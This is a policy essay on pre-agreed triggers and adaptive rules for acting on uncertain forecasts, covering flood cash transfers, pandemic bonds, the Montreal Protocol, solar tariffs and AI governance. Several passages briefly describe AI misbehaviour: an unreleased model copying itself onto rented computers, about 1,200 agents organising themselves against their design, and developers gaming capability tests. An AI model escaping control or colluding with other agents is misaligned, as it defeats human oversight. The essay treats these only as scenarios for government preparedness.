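Estimates of how much of the money was wasted differ. IDC's $70 billion would be about a seventh of the $500 billion total, while Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, thinks most of the spending was unproductive or misdirected. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, which coordinated the work between countries and had an obvious interest in defending it, said the bug would have "significantly disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world" without repairs (USINFO 2000). According to Quiggin, in *Y2K*, an American report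 that also declared the repairs a success still concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever failed. It was probably worthwhile to repair critical systems but an overreaction to treat almost every computer as critical.

This judgement rests partly on what was known at the time. Australia's Treasury argued before the event that companies could plan around the problem because they knew exactly when it would arrive, and that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence (The Canberra Times). Organisations could test a copy of a system by setting its clock forward. Some said they had done so and found many faults, but Quiggin complains that essentially no proper research backed these anecdotes. Governments spending billions could have paid for tests on a random sample of systems and published the results.

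Quiggin wrote 25 years later that almost nobody had changed their mind. An organisation with a hundred similar, unimportant machines could easily have collected better evidence by leaving ten unrepaired and counting how many failed on 1 January.

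## Do triggers agreed in advance work?

When a warning arrives, officials usually have to decide whether to believe it, what to do and who will pay. They can settle most of this beforehand by agreeing on a trigger, an observable threshold at which a specified measure starts. A trigger should shorten the policy lag. It may also prevent some overreactions, because officials choose the size of the measure while nobody is frightened. Aid agencies have released money this way for about a decade, so there is some evidence on how well it works. AI companies began using triggers more recently.

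### The parts of a trigger

Anyone designing a trigger has six things to decide. They need an indicator, such as the height of a river, and a threshold, such as 85 cm above the danger level. They also have to decide who declares that the indicator has reached the threshold, which measure then starts, where the money comes from, and how the measure ends if the danger passes.

One bad choice in a trigger's design can make it fail. Donors who waited for Somalia's famine declaration in 2011, for example, were in effect relying on an indicator that moved too late. Britain's vaccine contracts of 2009 took effect as planned but were hard to cancel. Ending a measure also needs its own threshold, usually lower than the one for starting it, because a measure often costs less to keep running than to set up. If both thresholds are the same, small fluctuations could start and stop the measure repeatedly.

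### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose an agency checks a flood forecast 1,000 times, and a severe flood follows 5% of the time. The agency's trigger catches 80% of floods but also goes off in 10% of the cases when no flood is coming. It will catch 40 of the 50 floods and raise 95 false alarms, so only 40 of its 135 activations, about 30%, will precede a real flood. The agency pays for the measure 135 times and benefits 40 times. The trigger is therefore worth having only if

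cost of the measure < 40/135 (about 30%) of the loss it avoids.

The agency could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more floods.

| Per 1,000 forecasts | Looser trigger | Stricter trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Floods caught, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Activations that precede a flood | 30% | 61% |

The looser trigger catches ten more floods but requires 86 more activations, so it is the better choice only if the measure costs less than 10/86, or about 12%, of the loss it avoids. If the measure costs 20%, either trigger is worth using, but the stricter one is better. The cheaper the measure, the more sensitive its trigger should be. An agency can also use both triggers, starting cheap preparations at a low threshold and expensive ones at a higher threshold.

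### Cash before the flood

The United Nations tried a two-stage trigger of this kind on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. On 4 July, forecasts showed a more than 50% chance that the river would soon spend three days above a flow it reaches about once in five years. The World Food Programme (WFP) began telephoning poor households to check that it could pay them. On 11 July, the five-day forecast passed the second threshold, 85 cm above the government's danger level. The money was already available from a UN emergency fund, and WFP sent the first payments three days later. It paid 23,434 households enough for about two weeks of food. In a severe flood in 2019, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

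*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the payments. The researchers could not choose recipients at random, so they compared households that WFP had selected for payment with households it had excluded. WFP had paid through a single mobile-money company, so families without an active account there received nothing, even if they were on the same lists and lived in the same villages as families who were paid. The team telephoned 6,803 selected households and 2,235 excluded ones 10 to 12 weeks after the flood.

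Children had eaten at least three meals the day before in 84% of the selected households and 80% of the others. Average life satisfaction was about 2.4 out of 10 in the selected households and 2.0 in the others. Selected households were also 23% more likely to have moved their livestock to safety. In a smaller survey two months later, 29% of the excluded households recalled going at least a whole day without food during the flood, compared with about 11% of those selected.

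People with active accounts were slightly better educated and may have differed in other ways. A bigger limitation is that the study compared early cash with no cash, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Newer randomised trials compare different payment timings.

| Trial | Early payment | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, floods | $115 | Same sum six weeks after the peak | Better food and wellbeing at first, none later |
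| Bangladesh, floods | $41 | Same sum a month after the peak | Same pattern as Nepal |
| North-east Nigeria, floods | $400 | Cash after the flood | More protective action, no clear gain in food |
| Niger, drought | Large early transfer | Usual aid in the lean season | Better food security, same livelihoods |
| Somalia, drought | $210 at once | Three payments of $70 | Fewer livestock lost |

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the first two trials, which randomly assigned 438 villages to early or later payment. Soon after the flood, families who had been paid early were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet and were less depressed. The other families caught up once WFP had paid them too. Early payment therefore spared people some weeks of hardship but did not leave them better off in the long run. In Nepal the payments were barely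 early, since they began two days after the flood peaked.

In Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee found that people who received cash before the flood did more to prepare and invested more in productive assets. The Niger trial, *The Earlier the Better?*, used satellite data to trigger payments before the lean season and found that these brought greater net benefits than the usual response.

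In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) reviewed this research for the aid organisation Mercy Corps. They think paying people early protects their livelihoods when the threatened loss is severe, the payment is large and they can do something useful in time. Somali herders in 2021 knew that forecasters expected drought, but many hesitated to sell animals early because they would lose money if the rains improved. A trigger gives people more time, which helps only if there is something useful they can do with it.

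These studies provide little evidence about false alarms, because the floods in Bangladesh and Nepal did arrive and the evaluations measured the effects of correct activations. Pople and colleagues point out that a mistaken payment still goes to a poor family. If the benefit to that family is worth half the payment's cost, the break-even point in the earlier example rises from 30% to about 46%, but this adjustment doesn't apply to a mistaken evacuation, which brings no similar benefit.

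Small differences in a rule can also greatly affect when it activates. The Bangladesh Red Crescent's own trigger for the Jamuna required a 50% chance of a one-in-ten-year flood. According to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?*, it activated on 24 June, ten days before the UN's first stage, although it was meant for a rarer flood than the UN's. The Red Crescent finished paying 3,789 households two weeks before the peak.

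### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried something similar for epidemics, with much worse results. After Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the Bank set up a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. In 2017 it sold pandemic bonds and related contracts that together provided up to $425 million. Investors earned 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points above a standard interest rate, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Pandemic bonds* (2021). In return, they would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met the agreed conditions.

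For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these conditions:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in developing countries
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory or other confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- exponential growth in cases, confirmed by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide

The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020. The terms required 20 deaths in a second country. By the summer of 2019, the virus had killed more than 1,800 people in Congo but only two in neighbouring Uganda, Strohecker reported. The fund was supposed to help stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics, but this condition delayed payment until an outbreak had already spread. In the 2014 epidemic, the monthly cost of an effective response rose about a hundredfold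 in roughly the time a payout would have taken, according to the Center for Global Development.

*Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, in Financial Advisor, quotes the fund's coordinator as saying it had been "operating the way it was designed to operate". This was partly true. The bonds had not paid out, but the fund also held donors' cash that a committee could release at its discretion, and the committee sent $61.4 million to fight Ebola in Congo. The flexible part of the fund therefore worked when the automatic part did not, though a committee can also refuse or delay.

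Covid-19 met the conditions, but slowly. China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019. *The devil's in the detail*, a critical review of such schemes, says the rules prevented the bonds from paying before 9 April. AIR Worldwide confirmed that the outbreak qualified on 17 April, 108 days after China's report. Ten days later, the fund divided the money among 64 countries, and it finished transferring it in September.

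It paid $195.84 million, an average of about $3 million per country. This was the maximum for a coronavirus, because the terms released all $150 million in the riskier class of bonds and contracts but only a sixth of the $275 million in the safer class. Meanwhile, the World Bank was making up to $160 billion available for the wider crisis.

The World Bank replies that the money came early for the poorest countries, which had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the bonds paid. But Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that 59 of those countries had already reported cases by then. The signs of a severe crisis were visible well before the payout.

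Meenan blames the growth condition for much of the delay. Waiting longer gives a more reliable picture because early case counts are erratic, and each extra condition lowers the premiums by making a payout less likely. But extra conditions can also block payouts in real emergencies. Meenan counts seven conditions, and if each independently held in 90% of such emergencies, all seven would hold in only 48%. He thinks the bonds might easily have failed to pay even for Covid-19 if reported cases had followed a slightly different path.

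Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, less than the bonds paid out, but that doesn't make the bonds a good purchase, since few people expected a pandemic within three years. *The devil's in the detail* cites an estimate that donors were paying $39 million a year for an expected payout of $20 million. Insurance can be worth buying at such a price if it provides money when nobody else can. These bonds mostly paid out after other money had begun to arrive. The World Bank did not renew them.

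### If-then commitments

AI developers' safety frameworks contain triggers known as if-then commitments. The "if" is a dangerous capability that the developer tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The "then" is a safeguard the developer promises to have in place for any model with that capability. The developer doesn't have to predict when such a model will exist, which is a big advantage when forecasts range from 2027 to 2050.

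However, the company itself chooses the indicator and threshold, runs the tests, declares the result and pays for the safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A developer's trigger also starts only the developer's own measures, because a company cannot close a border or order a rival to stop.

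There is some evidence that companies follow through. In 2025, for example, Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological weapons. Its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration of AI research is proving harder to apply. The plausible range in METR's November estimate includes values above and below the threshold, and Anthropic and a METR researcher disagree about whether the company has already reached it. When an estimate is too uncertain to show whether a threshold has been crossed, the person or body responsible for declaring it crossed effectively makes the decision.

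Companies can also change what they promised to do when a trigger is met. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures too, as well as on how dangerous the model is. This is not evidence that the company reached a threshold and then moved it. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

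### Has AI automated half of AI research?

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far off.

Whether the second trigger has been met depends on how it is defined. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites two figures from Anthropic. AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. In August, it completed only 26% of research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. Anthropic is well past 50% by the first measure but about halfway there by the second.

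The figure rose to 26% from 1% in March. A government that waited for 12 weeks of data before acting, as the pandemic bonds required, would have waited through more than half of that rise. The first trigger is also ambiguous, because people can disagree about how much help an AI system may receive and still count as working on its own.

Sarma and colleagues would use either trigger to prompt a reassessment, not to start a measure automatically. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

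This is sensible for expensive measures, but it makes the trigger much less useful. The UN could pay families in Bangladesh within three days because it had already decided what to do. If reaching a threshold only starts a discussion, officials still have to choose a measure and find the money. They could at least prepare a few complete plans in advance and choose between them during the reassessment.

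### Who would act?

Even an automatic trigger is useless if nobody can carry out the measure, as Mengesha and colleagues argued in August 2026. They give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. A government would need someone to detect the copy, an agency responsible for responding and the legal power to make the cloud company shut it down. Officials can check today whether they have these things, without estimating how likely such an escape is.

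This approach is called capability-based planning. Planners imagine many different emergencies, list what the government would need to be able to do in each, and give priority to abilities that are useful in many of them or essential in the worst. Defence planners have worked this way for decades. The results depend on which emergencies planners choose. The US government once based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism.

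Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to AI, using 28 scenarios and 65 government capabilities, of which they have rated only 13 so far. They judged that a government could improvise just one of the 13 during a crisis, and that some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system would require 12 of them at once. At most two people rated each capability, so these results are only illustrative. But they make it plausible that a government with half the capabilities it needs may be little better off than one with none.

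New reporting laws have the same gap. California has required large AI developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will follow in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues criticize such laws for assuming that someone in government can understand a report, contain the problem and repair the damage. Their suggestion that would be easiest to carry out is to choose the lead agency for each kind of crisis now.

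Capability planning doesn't replace triggers. It identifies what a government should have ready but not when to start paying for it, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, and no government can afford to prepare for everything.

### Gaming, blind spots and refusal

Triggers based on technology are easier to manipulate than those based on a river's height, because companies and governments can change what they measure. If crossing a threshold would delay a profitable product, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret an ambiguous result generously. Tests also become less useful even when nobody manipulates them. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that test questions have leaked into the data used to train models. They recommend tests that outsiders control, keep secret and regularly replace. This would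 make manipulation harder, though outsiders would still need access to models before release.

Even an indicator that is reported honestly can fail to measure what matters. The WHO's pandemic phases, for example, did not measure severity. The EU's threshold for the most capable AI models uses computing power, which is easy to check but only loosely related to risk. Neither of RAND's triggers would have detected the most alarming feature of the Hugging Face attack, which was that about 1,200 agents organised themselves when they were supposed to work separately. Using several indicators helps if any one of them is enough to start the measure. The pandemic bonds required all their indicators to be met at once, which made a miss more likely.

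The hardest problem is a government that doesn't want to act, because it can decline to say the threshold has been reached. The World Bank avoided this by leaving the decision to an outside firm with published rules. A government could do the same for AI, but the firm would need data that only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or do not say which figures companies must report.

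An agreed trigger still makes it more awkward for officials to refuse to act. They rarely have to explain why they ignored a warning, but once the river has passed the published mark, anyone can ask why they have not released the money. They are also less likely to refuse if the first measure is cheap. By the false-alarm calculation, a measure that costs 1% of the loss it avoids is worth starting even if 98 activations in 100 are mistaken. Demanding a company's internal data or putting an emergency team on standby could plausibly be that cheap. A government could let these measures start automatically and keep its discretion over those that would be costly to get wrong.

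## How can laws and plans be built to follow changing forecasts?

A trigger commits a government to one measure at one threshold. But experts may revise a forecast many times while a law is in force, and nobody can write down every response beforehand. Legislators can instead decide who may change the rules, how often and on what evidence.

### Tightening a treaty without ratifying it again

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

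A change to a treaty normally binds a country only once that country has ratified it, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for chemicals it already covers. After a scientific assessment, the parties can "adjust" the limits at one of their meetings if they received the proposal at least six months earlier. If they cannot reach a consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it, and usually takes effect six months after formal notice.

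The parties soon used this procedure. The American atmospheric agency NOAA lists the assessments with the decisions that followed, and the table adds the limits for developed countries.

| Scientific assessments | Next decision | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 and 1989 | London, June 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, November 1992 | End CFC use by 1996 |
| 1994 | Vienna, December 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs, which had partly replaced CFCs |

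In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the limits on CFCs, and the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They also agreed to control more chemicals, but that required an amendment, which had to be ratified. The amendment entered into force only in 1992, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

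Adjusting a limit takes so little effort that the parties to the Montreal Protocol can make small changes as well as large ones. In 1995, they lowered the HCFC cap by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" in the treaty's text (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). UNEP's official list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, includes adjustments from seven meetings, five of them between 1990 and 1999.

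The sequence of dates does not prove that the assessments caused the cuts, because manufacturers were also developing substitutes, which lowered the cost of each cut. But the parties had deliberately linked the cuts to the assessments. At their 1992 meeting, they discussed what the 1994 assessment should cover, so they knew when new evidence would arrive and had a meeting at which to act on it.

An AI treaty could use this procedure if it set a limit that governments could later tighten, such as a cap on the computing power a company may use for one training run. The procedure would not help with a danger the treaty left out, and it cannot make governments agree.

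### Fixed heights and movable dates

Thames Estuary 2100, a flood plan for London that the Environment Agency published in 2012, sets the height that each flood defence must eventually reach. If sea-level projections change, the agency changes the deadlines but not the heights, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Engineers can therefore design a wall without knowing exactly when London will need it. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

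The first full update, in 2023, changed some dates and kept others (the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of it | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |

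Climate London's *Tackling flood risk* (2023) attributes the earlier date for the upstream work to how often the agency was closing the barrier, rather than to a worse sea-level forecast. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave it open for more high tides. The sea had been rising faster, by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018 compared with 1.43 mm a year over the whole period since 1911, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). But *Tackling flood risk* says this was roughly in line with the 2012 plan's projections.

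The engineering news site IET gives a different reason than the agency does, reporting that improved climate models had shown a greater risk. Both explanations may be partly right, since higher seas mean more closures. But a much worse sea-level forecast should also have brought forward the barrier's own 2070 deadline, which did not move.

The date for deciding on the barrier moved because the agency now allows 30 years for planning and construction instead of 20. It also raised the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. A review of new climate forecasts alone would have missed these changes, and London might have started work too late even with correct forecasts.

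The plan also keeps options for the barrier open. Four of the seven have similar costs and benefits, so the agency wants to secure land for all of them. Doing so would cost money before anyone knows which land London will need, but it would stop developers from building on the only suitable sites.

So far the update has mostly changed the dates in the plan. An adaptive plan sets out when officials should act but doesn't guarantee them the money. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the work up to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than in 2012, and acknowledges that the main government grant will not cover it.

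### California's extreme scenario

California added a danger of unknown probability to its sea-level guidance for local planners, which the state updates about every five years. In 2017, the state's scientific advisers warned that rapid ice loss in Antarctica could raise the sea along the coast by about 10 feet by 2100. Eleven months later, the California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance* (2018) added this extreme scenario, called H++. It gave no probability for H++ but advised planners to consider it for high-stakes, long-term decisions.

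The council's staff recommended dropping the H++ scenario in June 2024. Kimball's *Consideration of Adoption of the State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) gave a new range of 1.6 to 3.1 feet for the expected sea level rise by 2100, though a higher rise remained possible. The California Ocean Protection Council's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that H++ assumed too much rise in the near term and was no longer physically plausible, given the IPCC's latest assessment.

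The guidance followed the upward revision much faster than the downward one. The council adopted H++ within a year of its advisers' report, but the proposal to remove it came 28 months after a national report had updated the American scenarios. Part of the delay is easy to defend, because the council convened a scientific task force, sent its work to three outside reviewers and gave the public 45 days to comment. Still, planners had to work with an outdated extreme scenario for more than two years.

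The California State Association of Counties (CSAC) says in *Public Comment Period Open for Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) that the extreme scenario had created considerable challenges for coastal planning. The guidance is not binding, but state law requires planners to use the best available science, and they often default to the guidance. The California Coastal Commission, which regulates development on the coast, also bases its policy on it. *Briefing and possible action on recommended updates to the California Coastal Commission* (Huckelbridge, Prahler and Ducklow, 2024) shows that the commission adopted the 2018 version eight months after the council did.

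The council says its advice is as precautionary as before, because planners must still examine a range of scenarios and choose according to how much risk they can tolerate. The method is indeed as precautionary, but it will often lead to a lower wall, which is appropriate if the evidence has improved.

Revising the scenario twice probably did limited damage, because many decisions had not yet been made. A 2023 law gives coastal governments until 2034 to produce sea-level plans. Under the guidance, many projects are also expected to start small and expand when the sea reaches set levels. A town that had only reserved space for a higher wall in 2019 would have lost much less when H++ was dropped than a town that had already built the wall.

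### Solar subsidies that adjusted themselves

A government can avoid some forecasting by using a formula that responds to what has already happened. Germany did this with its feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for solar power, usually fixed for 20 years from the date of installation. If solar panels become cheaper and the tariff for new installations stays the same, investors make larger profits and rush to build. The government therefore has to cut that tariff about as fast as costs fall, but nobody forecast those costs well.

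In 2010, pv magazine (2010) reported that Germany would cut the tariff by 9% a year, plus one percentage point for each gigawatt (GW) installed above a target of 3.5 GW:

annual cut = 9% + 1 point × (GW installed − 3.5)

Grau's *Responsive Adjustment of Feed-in Tariffs to Dynamic PV Technology Development* reports that investors installed about 7.5 GW in both 2010 and 2011. The formula cuts the tariff by 13% for that amount, which was too little. Suppose solar power costs 27 cents a unit to produce and the tariff is 30 cents. If costs fall by 20% and the tariff by 13%, the profit on new installations rises from 3 cents to 4.5 cents a unit, even though the market is already far above its target.

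Another fault was that investors knew when the next cut was due and hurried to finish installations before it. Unfried, in *Effects of a cut-off in feed-in tariffs on photovoltaic capacity*, also found that the system temporarily sped up installation and did not prevent overinvestment. Grau's simulations suggest that smaller, more frequent cuts would have kept Germany closer to its target.

Politicians also adjusted the formula. In January 2011 the German environment ministry announced that solar growth had again far exceeded expectations and proposed bringing forward cuts of up to 15% (Federal Ministry for the Environment, *Environment Minister Röttgen*, 2011). In *Compulsive Policy-making*, Hoppmann, Huenteler and Girod describe a longer cycle in which the government's fixes often caused the technological changes that forced it to intervene again.

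Germany's tariff formula was much better at slowing an overheated market than at reviving a weak one. The trade publication Recharge reported that annual installations later fell from more than 7 GW to under 1.9 GW, below a new target of 2.4 to 2.6 GW. Recharge also reported that when installations dropped to about 1.4 GW over 12 months, the formula stopped cutting the tariff but did not raise it.

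Spain's system failed faster. In 2007 the government offered a generous tariff for solar power and set a target of 400 megawatts (MW) by 2010. Once installations reached 85% of the target, developers had another 12 months to qualify for the same tariff, according to IJGlobal's *The cost of del sol?*. Installed capacity was 344 MW in September 2007, and developers added more than 2,600 MW in 2008, about half of all the solar capacity added worldwide that year, according to Greentech Media. By 2009 the solar industry was receiving over €2.6 billion a year for 2% of the country's electricity, according to IISD's *Fiscal deficit forces Spain to slash renewable energy subsidies*.

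The Spanish government saw in time that it was about to reach its target. It made the mistake of giving developers a year's notice without limiting how much they could build, even though a solar farm takes less than a year to finish. A cap on the capacity that could qualify during the notice period would have prevented most of the damage.

After Germany and Spain adopted automatic adjustments, both avoided further surges but missed their targets for solar capacity, according to Nuñez-Jimenez, Knoeri and colleagues (2020), in *Can designs inspired by control theory keep deployment policies effective and cost-efficient*. They tested a formula that engineers use to keep machines at a steady temperature or speed:

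monthly change = a × current gap + b × sum of past gaps + c × change in the gap

The gap is the difference between the target and the result. The first term corrects the current gap, the second corrects a gap that persists, and the third responds to how quickly the gap is growing or shrinking. Unlike the German formula, this one can raise the subsidy as well as cut it. The team simulated the German market from 2000 to 2016 with about 21,000 artificial households and companies, and found that such formulas could have followed the targets more closely at lower cost. They had fitted the model to the same years, so the real gain might be smaller.

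### Reading every forecast but acting on fewer

The British government had the opposite problem to Spain's and reacted to forecasts too readily. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent forecaster, used to judge twice a year whether the government was on course to meet its borrowing rules. In October 2024 the government had a margin of £9.9 billion. By March 2025 the OBR was forecasting a shortfall of £4.1 billion, and ministers cut planned spending, including welfare, until the margin was £9.9 billion again. A change of £14 billion is small for a government that spends more than £1 trillion a year, and forecasts of borrowing several years ahead are often wrong by more than £14 billion.

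In November 2025 the government decided that the OBR would formally test the rules only once a year, although it would still publish two forecasts. If forecasting error alone gives each test a 20% chance of showing a breach, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false breach in two tests is 36%. The government also raised its margin to about £22 billion, which makes a false breach less likely in any test.

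The disadvantage is that the formal response to a real problem may be delayed by up to a year. That delay is acceptable for public debt, which builds up over decades, but it would have been disastrous in March 2020, when COVID-19 infections were doubling every few days. The faster a danger can grow, the shorter the gap between decisions should be, and policymakers should be able to reopen a decision early.

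### Standing advisers and a duty to reply

Scientific panels also have to choose how often to report. The IPCC's last three assessments of the physical climate came out in 2007, 2013 and 2021. The gaps of six to eight years give governments time to review the drafts and agree on the summary, which makes the findings harder for them to reject later. The panel publishes special reports in between, but a forecast can still change several times before the next full assessment.

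AI needs more frequent expert reports. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts, first appeared in January 2025, followed by two shorter updates that autumn and a second full report in February 2026. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI and asked it to report every year. An annual report alone would be slow to reflect changes in a year like 2026, when the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April and again in November. Short interim updates are a sensible answer, especially if governments treat them as information and save most major decisions for a fixed date.

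A panel's advice has more effect if someone is required to respond to it. Britain's Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament every summer, and the government must reply by mid-October. Ministers must also give reasons if they set a legal emissions limit that differs from the committee's advice. They accepted the recommended level for each of the first six limits, which cover 2008 to 2037.

The duty to reply seems to influence what governments promise more than what they do. The committee has repeatedly criticised ministers for lacking the policies to meet the limits, and in 2025 it did not rate delivery as good in any area of preparing for climate change. The limits are also legally binding and campaigners have enforced them in court, so the duty's own effect is hard to isolate.

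Adding such a duty to AI policy would still take little effort. Britain's prime minister chose to publish the AI Security Institute's warning in November 2026, but no law required him to answer it. A deadline for replying would also give officials a reason to prepare options before the next warning.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update some of its rules as technology changes, without a new law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most capable class, which has stricter obligations, if training it took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The Commission can change this threshold by adopting a "delegated act". The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter class if it judges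 the model to be as capable as others in that class.

This power matters because a fixed threshold soon stops measuring what it was meant to. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that each year developers use four to five times as much computing power for training and algorithms become about three times as efficient. At those rates, after two years a developer could match a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations with about a ninth as many, while the largest models would use 16 to 25 times as many as before.

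The Commission would need to lower the threshold to about 10²⁴ to keep covering models with the same abilities, but raise it to about 2 × 10²⁶ to cover only the leading ones. The two figures differ roughly 200-fold after two years. A formula could calculate either one, but someone first has to decide whether the law should cover models with dangerous abilities or only the most advanced models. The Act defines the more strictly regulated class by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model comes out.

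Computing power is also becoming a less complete measure of AI capability. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that many recent improvements came from further training after the main run and from letting models work longer on each problem. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their AI rules every three or six months and use several indicators, though nobody has tested this proposal.

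The Commission had not used its power to change the threshold by August 2025, when the rules for these models began to apply. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because it had little experience to go on. Other EU laws give the Commission similar powers, which it uses routinely, and Parliament and the member states seldom object. The largest update to the AI Act so far, the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, took only eight months through ordinary legislation. The Centre for Future Generations had predicted that the Act would be difficult to amend because it took more than three years to pass, but the postponement suggests that the EU can amend it quickly when enough governments and companies want the same change.

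A good updating clause helps little if nobody enforces the law. Ojanen and colleagues questioned European specialists, who broadly agreed that keeping AI law up to date would depend more on enforcement and resources than on the law's technical details. Very few of these specialists worked in industry, and companies might have put more weight on clear definitions.

### What flexible rules cost

Companies find it harder to plan when the rules can change. An investor who fears a lower tariff will demand a higher return, so the public may pay more for the same solar farm. Spain made this worse by changing the terms of existing contracts after the boom. Applying changes only to new projects is usually fairer, but companies may then hurry to start before the deadline. If the EU announced a lower computing threshold a year ahead, developers could begin large training runs early to escape it. The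 Commission could prevent this by giving short notice, or by exempting existing models only until their next major update.

Frequent reviews also give interest groups more chances to influence the rules, since companies with millions at stake are far more likely than most voters to follow a technical review and attend its meetings. The German ministry drew up its 2011 proposal jointly with the solar industry's association, so companies receiving the subsidy were helping to set it. The proposal made cuts come sooner, however, so it is not clear evidence of capture. Publishing the evidence and using outside reviewers, as California did, makes it easier to see whether a change was based on science or lobbying.

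Flexible rules can also take decisions away from elected politicians. A country can be bound by a Montreal adjustment it opposed, although its government accepted that possibility when it joined. The Commission's choice between a threshold of 10²⁴ and one of 2 × 10²⁶ would determine which companies the strict rules cover, so it is too important to treat as a technical correction. Legislators could keep control by stating the threshold's purpose and letting the Commission move it within a set range. A change outside that range would need a new vote.
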